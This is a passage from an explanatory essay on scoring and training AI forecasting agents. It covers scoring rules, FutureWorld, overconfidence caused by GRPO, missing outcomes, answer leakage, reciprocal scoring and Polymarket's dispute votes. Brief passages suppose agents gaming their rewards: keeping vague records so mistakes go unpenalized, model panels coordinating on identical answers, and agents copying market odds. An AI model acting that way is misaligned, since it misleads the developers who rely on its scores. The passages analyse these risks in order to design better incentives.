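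Dropping disputed cases can inflate an agent's score in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 refunds are clearly right, 8 are clearly wrong and 12 end in unresolved disputes. Leaving out the disputes gives an accuracy of 91%, but if half of the disputed refunds were wrong, the true accuracy is 86%. An agent rewarded only on the clear cases might also learn to keep vague records, since mistakes that nobody can prove go unpenalized. The developer should at least report the number of dropped cases next to the score and audit some of them.

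### Why a first prize rewards overconfidence

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best average score. If only the winner gets a prize, forecasters want to beat everyone else instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this changes their best strategy.

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival for a prize says 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

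Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts get better odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is:

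1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here a score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example, if the forecaster reports her true belief, she has a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't, which averages 50.5% when weighted by that belief. Reporting 95% instead would lower her average chance to 49.4%.

The drawback is that a slightly better forecaster wins only slightly more often than chance. Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but the number needed can be very large. If every event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% needs about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of beating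 one who says 90%. Comparing their average Brier scores would take about 170 questions, if both still gave those forecasts.

Many organisers settle for weaker incentives. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. It considers this essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. The Good Judgment Project paid volunteers $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, although it rewarded rank through leaderboards and the superforecaster title.

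A developer who tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score is also running a winner-take-all contest, even if no version forecasts strategically. Suppose 80% of refunds are right, and one version always gives a refund an 80% chance of being right while another always gives it 90%. The overconfident version has the better Brier score 80% of the time after one outcome and 38% of the time after ten.

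## FutureWorld: training forecasting agents on the next day's outcomes

Tournaments use Brier scores to rank forecasters. A developer can also use them as rewards, so that an AI agent becomes more likely to repeat the searches and reasoning behind its better forecasts. The obstacle is that these rewards have to wait for outcomes. Han and colleagues built FutureWorld, a system for training forecasting agents, and kept the wait to about a day by asking only about events due to be decided the next day.

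The system follows a daily timetable:

1. At 20:00, it gives the agent 500 yes-or-no questions drawn from public websites.
2. The agent attempts each question four times. Each time, it must search the web at least once and then state a probability.
3. The system stores every attempt, including the searches and the reasoning.
4. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes on the websites the questions came from.
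5. It fills in the reward for each stored attempt, which is minus the Brier score. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.
6. The training program updates the model.

The program compares the four attempts at each question using group relative policy optimisation, with the usual division by the group's standard deviation. It trains only on text the agent wrote, because the search results came from outside.

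### Eight days of training

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days and saved a copy of each after every day's training. They tested all the copies and the untrained originals on the same 500 questions on the same day, so no version had easier questions or fresher news than another.

Accuracy, which counted any forecast of 50% or more as a yes, generally rose with each day of training. Brier scores improved, and calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, gradually fell. For example, if events that an agent rates at about 80% happen 65% of the time, the gap for those forecasts is 15 percentage points. The trained models also did better in most subject areas, so one easy topic doesn't explain the gains.

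A second test included multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the agents hadn't practised. All three agents did better after training, and on some days they beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But this test had at most 50 questions a day, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 47 to 22 between 3 May and 5 May, so beating it on a particular day is weak evidence that an agent forecasts better.

Han and colleagues didn't block prediction markets from the search results, so the agents may also have learned to look up the odds. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much market prices help. When models could see the price, their Brier scores were between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189. Hiding the price made the leading models' scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training in that study. An agent that repeats the market's forecast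 may still be useful, but its score is a poor measure of its own research.

### How the training method can cause overconfidence

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but dividing by the standard deviation can undo this. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the agent forecasts 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% in four attempts. The table shows the advantage, or adjusted reward, that each attempt would get.

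| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.46 | +1.27 | −0.37 | +0.005 |
| 60% | −0.32 | +0.51 | +0.02 | +0.015 |
| 70% | +0.57 | −0.38 | +0.19 | +0.005 |
| 80% | +1.20 | −1.41 | +0.16 | −0.025 |

The honest forecast of 60% does best without the division, but with it 70% does best and even 80% beats 60%. High forecasts lose a lot when the event doesn't happen, but the rewards are also more spread out then, so the division shrinks the loss.

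Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found this overconfidence in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). After standard training without safeguards, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When they removed the division, the share was 7.9%, although the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. FutureWorld's models became better calibrated over their eight days, but a developer planning a longer run should watch for forecasts drifting towards 0% or 100%.

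### The missing third of the outcomes

Over five days of observation, FutureWorld dropped an average of 35.65% of questions because they had no retrievable outcome at 20:30. That is about 178 of each day's 500 questions and 713 of its 2,000 attempts. Sometimes the event had happened but the website hadn't yet published the result. Other events had been postponed or cancelled.

Dropping questions does little harm if the reason for dropping them is unrelated to the answer. For example, a website that posts all its football scores at midnight will miss the deadline whether the home team wins or loses. The agent gets less practice on football, but the scores it does see are typical.

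Training becomes biased if one answer is easier to find than the other. Suppose 20 of 100 possible resignations happen. A resignation makes headlines, so the system finds 90% of the yes outcomes by the next evening. It finds only 60% of the no outcomes, because few websites report that a minister is still in office. It keeps 18 yes outcomes and 48 no outcomes, so the agent learns that such resignations happen 27% of the time instead of 20%. The system in this example drops 34% of the questions, which is close to the share FutureWorld actually drops.

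Postponements could cause the opposite error. If a parliament delays a vote, the right answer to "Will the vote happen by tomorrow?" is no. But if the system can't match the new date to the original question, it will discard the case. The agent then learns mostly from votes that went ahead and becomes too confident in official schedules.

A test that excludes unresolved questions in the same way won't reveal either error. The developer needs to keep looking for the missing outcomes and compare them with the ones that arrived on time. If the share of yes answers is the same in both groups, dropping the late ones probably did little harm. Otherwise, the developer can give more weight to the kinds of outcome that often arrive late, much as Yasui and colleagues reweighted clicks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that giving up after one attempt wastes useful outcomes, so their 50-question test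 waits two days instead of one.

Refunds would need a much longer wait. Mistakes come to light before good refunds can be confirmed, so a developer who trained only on refunds resolved within a week would be training almost entirely on failures.

### When outcomes take weeks

Even in FutureWorld, training lags slightly because the agent makes Tuesday's forecasts half an hour before Monday's outcomes arrive. On this schedule, every batch of forecasts after the first is used to train a version of the agent one update newer than the version that made it.

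With a nine-week delay, the agent would answer 31,500 questions before its first update. Outcomes would then arrive daily, but for the next nine weeks they would all be for forecasts made by the untrained model.

Training on such old attempts can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and the untrained model forecast 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% in its four attempts. The 80% forecast scores best on average, so training makes the agent more likely to give it. This helps at first, but once the agent has learned to forecast 70%, training on more of these old attempts moves it back towards 80%.

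The usual correction weights each piece of text by the current version's probability of writing it divided by the old version's. If the current version is a tenth as likely as the old one to forecast 80%, the old attempt counts a tenth as much. This prevents most of the damage, but the agent then learns very little from the attempt.

The ratios become unreliable when they are multiplied over a long task. If the current version is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole attempt is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A few such attempts could dominate an update. Turtel and colleagues' version of group relative policy optimisation therefore uses a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of a word) and limits its effect. Once the current version is more than 20% likelier than the old one to write a well-rewarded token, that token stops influencing the update. The limit keeps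 training stable, but more of the old attempts go unused as the agent changes.

A ratio can't provide evidence about anything the old version never tried. The developer also must record the old version's probabilities accurately. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* explains that the software that runs a model and the software that trains it can give different probabilities for the same text, even when the model hasn't changed. These differences bias the updates and need a similar correction.

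### Training on questions already resolved

Old outcomes remain useful for training even after the forecasts originally made about them have lost their value. A developer can give the current version of an agent last year's question, show it only what people knew then, and score its forecast immediately. This works because a forecast, unlike a decision about a refund, doesn't affect the outcome.

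Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date when the question was open and supplied news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes. Their best system dropped the division by the standard deviation, also trained on about 100,000 automatically generated questions, and combined seven forecasts for each test question. These are the results on 1,265 later questions.

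| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Best trained system | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained system beat a much larger model but was still well behind the market.

The forecasting company Mantic used a similar approach with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and about 10,000 questions. Its research agents gathered evidence on every question before training began. Thinking Machines reports that training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only three points.

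A model trained on evidence collected in advance can't practise searching or look for something the researchers missed. Afifi and colleagues let their agent search during training, as in FutureWorld, but used 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions, with market prices hidden, it had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, better than the agent and all the frontier models that Afifi and colleagues say it beat. The market scored 0.189. Training made the agent less overconfident, but the results don't show that it became good at finding evidence.

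### How the answer leaks

Training and testing on past events removes the wait for outcomes, but the agent may find out what happened. The most direct way is through training data that includes news from after the event. Developers can avoid this by using only questions resolved after the model's training data ends.

Web searches are harder to control. A page published in May can contain a paragraph added in July, and search engines sometimes give the wrong date. Afifi and colleagues used three filters. The first blocked prediction markets and sites that copy them, the second removed results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and the third used a language model to check what was left for hints about the outcome.

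Strict filters also remove legitimate evidence. In one example, the agent had to forecast on 11 June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters rejected a Wikipedia article about the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and a page about the 2024 election. Using the remaining evidence, the agent reasoned about what Trump might do "if elected" in 2024. It forecast a 20% chance of a meeting, and the answer was no, so it got an excellent Brier score of 0.04 even though its reasoning was almost two years out of date.

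An offline archive is easier to control than the live web. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2026) uses one to train and test models on questions written automatically from daily news. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by cutting off network access. It gives an agent a fixed set of files about past research and asks, for example, which of four newer papers will get the most citations. Every agent has the same files, so one that does better must have used them better or already known the answer. To check for prior knowledge, Ye and colleagues included questions about awards for older papers that the models could have memorized. Citation counts can be verified, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality.

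The choice of questions can give away answers too. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, and one of them asks whether a company will go bankrupt by December. That question can have resolved by June only if the company has already gone bankrupt. A model trained on many such questions would learn to say yes whenever the deadline is far away. Turtel and colleagues prevented this in their test by including only questions that were scheduled to close before they collected the data.

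Training questions can also reveal the answers to test questions. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. A research summary written for a training question about November 2025 could mention a May event that settled a test question. Mantic tested the model on questions it hadn't seen, but this overlap could still have raised its score. Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. avoided the problem by testing only on questions later than those used in training.

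A retailer would face the same risks if it tested a returns agent on old cases. By June, its database might list the headphones charge as "reversed after dispute", which would reveal the card issuer's ruling. The retailer would need a copy of the record as it stood on 2 March, but most databases overwrite old entries unless they are set up to keep a history.

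## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: scoring forecasts nobody can check yet

FutureWorld keeps the wait for outcomes to a day, and training on old questions removes it, but neither approach helps with a question about the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

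Some of the tournament's 172 questions were due to resolve within about two years, others in 2030 or 2050, and the last in 2100. Participants estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's research director explains these definitions in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median forecasts come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

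| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Brier scores for these forecasts would come too late to reward anyone. Rewards based on them would also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs about extinction. The organisers could pay out only if humanity survived, so a forecaster who cared only about the money should say 0%, whatever she believed. A single outcome would also barely separate the two groups' scores. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 6% gets 0.0036.

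The institute therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, which it could score as soon as everyone had answered. It tried out bonuses for people who did this accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed a strict version of this idea the year before:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions and splits them into two groups that can't communicate.
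2. Each forecaster researches the question and submits a forecast, knowing that the score will depend on the other group.
3. The organiser finds each group's median, which a few wild guesses can't move much.
4. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between their own forecast and the other group's median.

In this invented example, ten people forecast the chance of a catastrophe, in per cent.

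| | Forecasts | Median | Penalties, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 | 4 | 16, 9, 1, 1, 49 |
| Group B | 1, 3, 5, 8, 20 | 5 | 9, 1, 1, 16, 256 |

The person in group A who said 12% would have scored better by saying 5%, but she couldn't see group B's forecasts. If she expected skilled people who studied the question to arrive at the truth, her best guess about their median was also her best guess about the answer.

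This reasoning can fail. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all forecast the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could settle on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number they settle on, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. 500 million becomes the only stable answer if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work and they all expect serious work to lead to the same number.

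The second condition is doubtful for extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other side's views much.

A forecaster may also know something that the other group doesn't, and can then score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The person who finds it still has to persuade the rest of the team, or the median won't move. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest making people explain their forecasts and keeping the other team's members anonymous.

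### Two experiments

The first experiment used questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID cases in India and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who got the prizes.

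| Basis for the prizes | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are standardized errors, so lower is better. On people's best estimates, predicting the panel and predicting the outcomes worked equally well. On the full range from each person's low estimate to their high one, predicting the panel did slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin. Both methods clearly beat the lottery.

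This was an easier test than the tournament because the panel's 17 members were competing for prizes for predicting the actual outcomes. The forecasts that others tried to predict were therefore tied to the truth, which is not the case when a panel forecasts the year 2100.

In the second experiment, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID under each of 13 policies or sets of policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams worked separately for two weeks in the summer of 2020, and their bonuses depended on the other team's medians. They ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but the average difference between their reports and their beliefs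 was only about 15%.

### Peer prediction

Older methods for scoring answers without an outcome use questions about people's own experience. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed peer prediction for cases such as product reviews.

Their numerical example can be applied to headphones. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be well or badly made, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if it is well made and 45% if it isn't. A buyer whose pair breaks should suspect that the model is badly made, but still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be happy. If the retailer paid reviewers for agreeing with the next reviewer, she could expect to earn more by hiding the fault.

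Peer prediction instead converts each review into a forecast of the next one and applies a proper scoring rule. A bad review becomes a 54% forecast that the next review will be good, and a good review becomes a 71% forecast. With the logarithmic score, the buyer with the broken pair can expect:

- for an honest bad review, (0.54 × ln 0.54) + (0.46 × ln 0.46) = −0.69
- for a false good review, (0.54 × ln 0.71) + (0.46 × ln 0.29) = −0.75

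Honest reviewing gives a buyer the best expected score only if the retailer knows the percentages and the buyers accept them. Good and bad experiences must also lead to different forecasts of the next review, and the buyer must believe that the next reviewer will be honest. If she expects the next review to be good regardless, a false good review gets ln 0.71 = −0.34 and an honest bad one gets ln 0.54 = −0.62. Reviewers who praise everything would all score better than honest ones.

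### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the percentages. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

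The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose the headphones are badly made and a large group of buyers answer honestly. Then 55% report a bad experience, while the average prediction was about 37.5%, so a bad report scores ln(0.55 ÷ 0.375) = +0.38. The other 45% report a good experience, while the average prediction was about 61%, so a good report scores −0.30.

The buyer with the broken pair can't be sure the model is badly made. She should put the chance at 79%, and on this part of the score she can expect +0.15 if she tells the truth and −0.19 if she lies.

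The organiser never has to learn the truth, which the blog post *Surprising Popularity* calls a big advantage. But the group must be large enough, and participants must start from the same beliefs, treat their own experience as evidence about other people's, and expect others to be honest. A reader's comment on *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) points out that any method that scores people only by other people's reports lets them coordinate on an answer none of them believes. Some prediction markets take a similar risk by rewarding token holders who vote with the majority on a disputed outcome.

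### When everyone makes the same mistake

Honest people can also agree and be wrong. In the reciprocal scoring example, adding ten percentage points to all ten forecasts would leave every penalty unchanged, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the forecasts are about right or ten points too low.

The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* excludes this problem by assumption. Each forecaster receives independent evidence that is correct on average, so individual errors cancel out in a large group. Real forecasters read the same news and studies, so their errors may not cancel out.

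The COVID teams, which forecast total US deaths as well as comparing policies, illustrate the danger. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, about 99,000 below the actual number of almost 379,000, though that outcome was still near the top of the range they considered likely. They did worse on 2021. Their median was about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

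How organisers ask a question can also bias every forecast in the same direction. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a reader's comment on its announcement. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among tournament participants. Two groups that answer in the same format could agree closely while sharing the same bias.

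Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, defend reciprocal scoring as a "silver-standard" measure, without claiming that agreement proves anything. They propose pairing every slow-resolving question with a reciprocal one, and giving the reciprocal scores weight only where they prove useful, for instance by predicting real outcomes. Their case also depends on medians being more accurate than most of the individual forecasts behind them.

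### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the results partly support that case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median forecasts still didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

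Both groups' forecasts about AI were wrong in the same direction. The table below shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The last three columns treat each probability as a single yes-or-no forecast and compare a reciprocal penalty with real Brier scores.

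| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Squared difference between the groups | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.015 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Reading long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.055 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.004 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

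Someone who always said 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The groups came closest to agreeing on the Olympiad, where both made their worst forecasts. On average, superforecasters gave the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Superforecasters came closer than the experts on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $4.50 a kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One group's general pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain the errors, and an organiser couldn't have fixed them by adding the same correction to every forecast.

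Reciprocal scores would have favoured lower estimates of long-term risk, because people in the tournament who were better at predicting others' views gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction. They may have understood the evidence better. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which is a mistake about other people and not necessarily about AI. Accuracy on the resolved questions doesn't settle the matter, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and views on long-term risk.

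The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The two groups may still disagree about AI after these questions resolve. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One side put the chance of an AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. Karger says in the interview that the most informative short-term question they found would close only about one percentage point of that gap, on average, by 2030.

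### Scoring an agent by what other models think

A developer with thousands of open refunds could ask a panel of language models how likely each refund is to be right, and reward the agent for matching their median estimate. The panel would answer within seconds, but its models might all make the same error. Suppose their training data included many closed tickets and few card disputes, so they give a typical refund a 95% chance of being right when the true figure is 80%.

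| The agent's forecast | Penalty for differing from the panel | Expected Brier score once outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0225 | 0.160 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.1825 |

The reward would train an accurate agent to become overconfident. Adding models to the panel would make its median steadier but wouldn't move it towards 80% unless the new models made different mistakes, and language models' errors are often correlated. Adding a judge with different information, such as a warehouse inspector, would help more.

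Training would also make coordination more likely. If the developer rewards the panel's models for agreeing with one another, they can all score perfectly by giving every refund the same probability. Training can lead to this without any planning by the models, because it reinforces whatever raises their agreement.

The 2021 experiment suggests a better design, in which the developer trains or selects the panel on real outcomes and uses the panel's predicted ratings to reward the agent only while outcomes are missing. This design still requires random audits of refunds. Miller and colleagues note that an organiser with independent information can score people's reports against it directly, and use other people's reports to make the scores more reliable. If only 80% of the refunds that the panel rated 95% likely to be right were right when audited, the developer could lower the panel's ratings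 to match. The developer would have to repeat the audits as training changed the agent.

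## Polymarket's Iran peace contract: settling a disputed question by vote

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, sells Yes and No shares in future events, and has to pay one side even when people disagree about what happened. Each winning share pays $1, and the others pay nothing. If traders dispute the result, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it, and those in the minority lose some of their tokens. As in reciprocal scoring, the voters do best by matching one another, but their vote also decides which traders get paid.

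In June 2026, they had to decide whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a permanent peace.

### What counted as permanent

Traders bet on whether the two countries would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal their lasting end. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* adds that the rules required a signed treaty or definitive public confirmation from both governments. Statements of progress didn't count, and neither did a temporary extension of the ceasefire announced in April.

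| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | Pakistan's prime minister announces a deal for the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts" |
| 14 June | Donald Trump writes that the deal is complete. That night, someone proposes settling the contract as Yes, and a challenger soon disputes it |
| 15 June | The deadline arrives. Newly released details describe a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz and further negotiations |
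| 17 June | Trump tells reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them" |

Traders holding Yes shares argued that both governments had confirmed a deal in time. Iran's Supreme National Security Council had said the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding. Traders holding No shares replied that nobody had signed a final document and that parts of the arrangement were temporary (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). They also said the formal signing came only on 17 June (CTech, *Was the Iran deal real?*).

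The Yes side had the better case on the wording, because the memorandum called for an "immediate and permanent end to military operations". Its case on confirmation was weaker. The memorandum also gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, which looks like the progress that the rules excluded. The continued attacks that CTech mentions don't settle the question, since governments can break a permanent agreement.

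By the morning of 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes, and Yes became the final result. One trader told CTech that he lost 100,000 shekels after passing up a chance to sell his No shares at an 80% loss. Another, Omer Agniyahu, lost about $2,300.

Press reports gave very different sizes for the market, partly because Polymarket offered the same question with several deadlines. Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reported that trading across all deadlines had passed $345 million by 15 June, but only $66 million of that was on the 15 June contract. Trading on that contract passed $120 million two days later, and CTech eventually put it at $177 million, out of $479 million for all deadlines. These figures count a share again each time it changes hands, so they are larger than the sums traders won and lost.

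More than half of the trading in the 15 June contract therefore came after the dispute had begun. By then, the price was mainly a forecast of how the token holders would vote. In such cases, a developer who trains a forecasting agent on Polymarket's results, as Turtel and colleagues did, is training it to predict the resolver's decision.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle. An oracle supplies programs on a blockchain with facts about the outside world, and this one is optimistic because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the procedure:

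1. A proposer names the winning outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A first dispute opens a new round, with a second proposal and another bond.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, UMA holders debate the evidence on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about two days.
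5. The winner of a dispute gets their own bond back and half of the loser's.

A disputed question takes four to six days to settle. According to UMA, voters have 24 hours to submit a hidden vote and another 24 to reveal it, so they can't copy votes already cast. Each voter's influence is proportional to the number of tokens they have staked, or deposited with the system.

According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a vote settles a question only if at least 5 million tokens take part and 65% of all staked tokens back the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to the next voting round. When the system launched in 2023, its rules let voters delete a question that had rolled over four times. OpenZeppelin (2026), in a security audit of newer software linking Polymarket to UMA, warns that the code does not limit how long a market can stay unresolved.

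The bond is usually $750, but the amount is not fixed. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that lets Polymarket change the bond, the length of the challenge window and the list of permitted proposers for individual questions. The audit describes a system with those controls.

The two-hour window would be too short for a returns desk. The customer with the cracked headphones disputed her charge four days after the inspection, and she couldn't have objected before she knew about it. The window has to start when the people affected learn of the decision.

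### When a challenge pays

Suppose someone is considering whether to dispute a proposal. If B is the bond and s is the share of the loser's bond that goes to the winner, a successful challenge earns sB. It may also rescue the value of shares the challenger already owns, which we can call V. A failed challenge costs B. If the chance of success is p, challenging is worthwhile on average when:

p(sB + V) > (1 − p)B

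Rearranging gives:

p > B ÷ (B + sB + V)

With Polymarket's usual figures, B is $750 and s is ½. Someone with no shares in the market needs a chance above 750 ÷ 1,125, or 67%. For someone with $2,300 at stake, like Agniyahu, the threshold is 750 ÷ 3,425, or 22%. His actual threshold would be somewhat lower, because $2,300 is the amount he lost, and winning shares pay more than they cost.

The calculation assumes that nobody else will challenge and that one challenge is enough to change the result. In practice, reaching a vote takes two disputes. A trader who pays for both, and either wins both or loses both, risks $1,500 to gain $750 plus V. With $2,300 at stake, the threshold rises to 33%.

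| Value of the challenger's shares if the challenge succeeds | Chance of success needed, one challenge |
|---|---|
| $0 | 67% |
| $80 | 62% |
| $2,300 | 22% |
| $200,000 | 0.4% |

The last row is close to a real case. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a trader in another disputed market who had bet $19,610 and stood to collect about $200,000. A $750 bond was too small to deter him from even a very weak challenge, but it would deter most customers with an $80 refund at stake, including many who were probably right.

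A fixed bond therefore can't work for both this trader and the headphones customer. When s is ½, the bond must be twice the value at stake to discourage challenges with less than an even chance of success. That would be $400,000 for the trader and $160 for the customer, and few customers would risk $160 to recover $80. With a $20 bond, the customer would need only an 18% chance of success to break even. A retailer would do better to let customers object for free and screen weak complaints some other way.

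### Who may propose, and how often disputes occur

Someone who holds no shares can also make money from bonds by disputing a proposal that is clearly wrong. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) acknowledges that some people encouraged newcomers to make bad proposals and then disputed them for profit. Winning such a dispute was worth $375 at the usual bond.

Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals to a list of approved accounts, though anyone can still dispute a proposal. Its instructions still say that anyone can propose. The first list had 37 accounts, each with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. They had made 96% of recent proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The requirement later dropped to five proposals in six months, which raised the number of accounts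 to 177 by November, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* lists much the same requirement as current.

UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. It compared August with a period beginning in September, so a different mix of questions could explain some of the drop. A proposer who correctly predicts a mistaken vote counts as accurate, because UMA measures accuracy against its own resolutions.

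Published figures on disputes seem to conflict:

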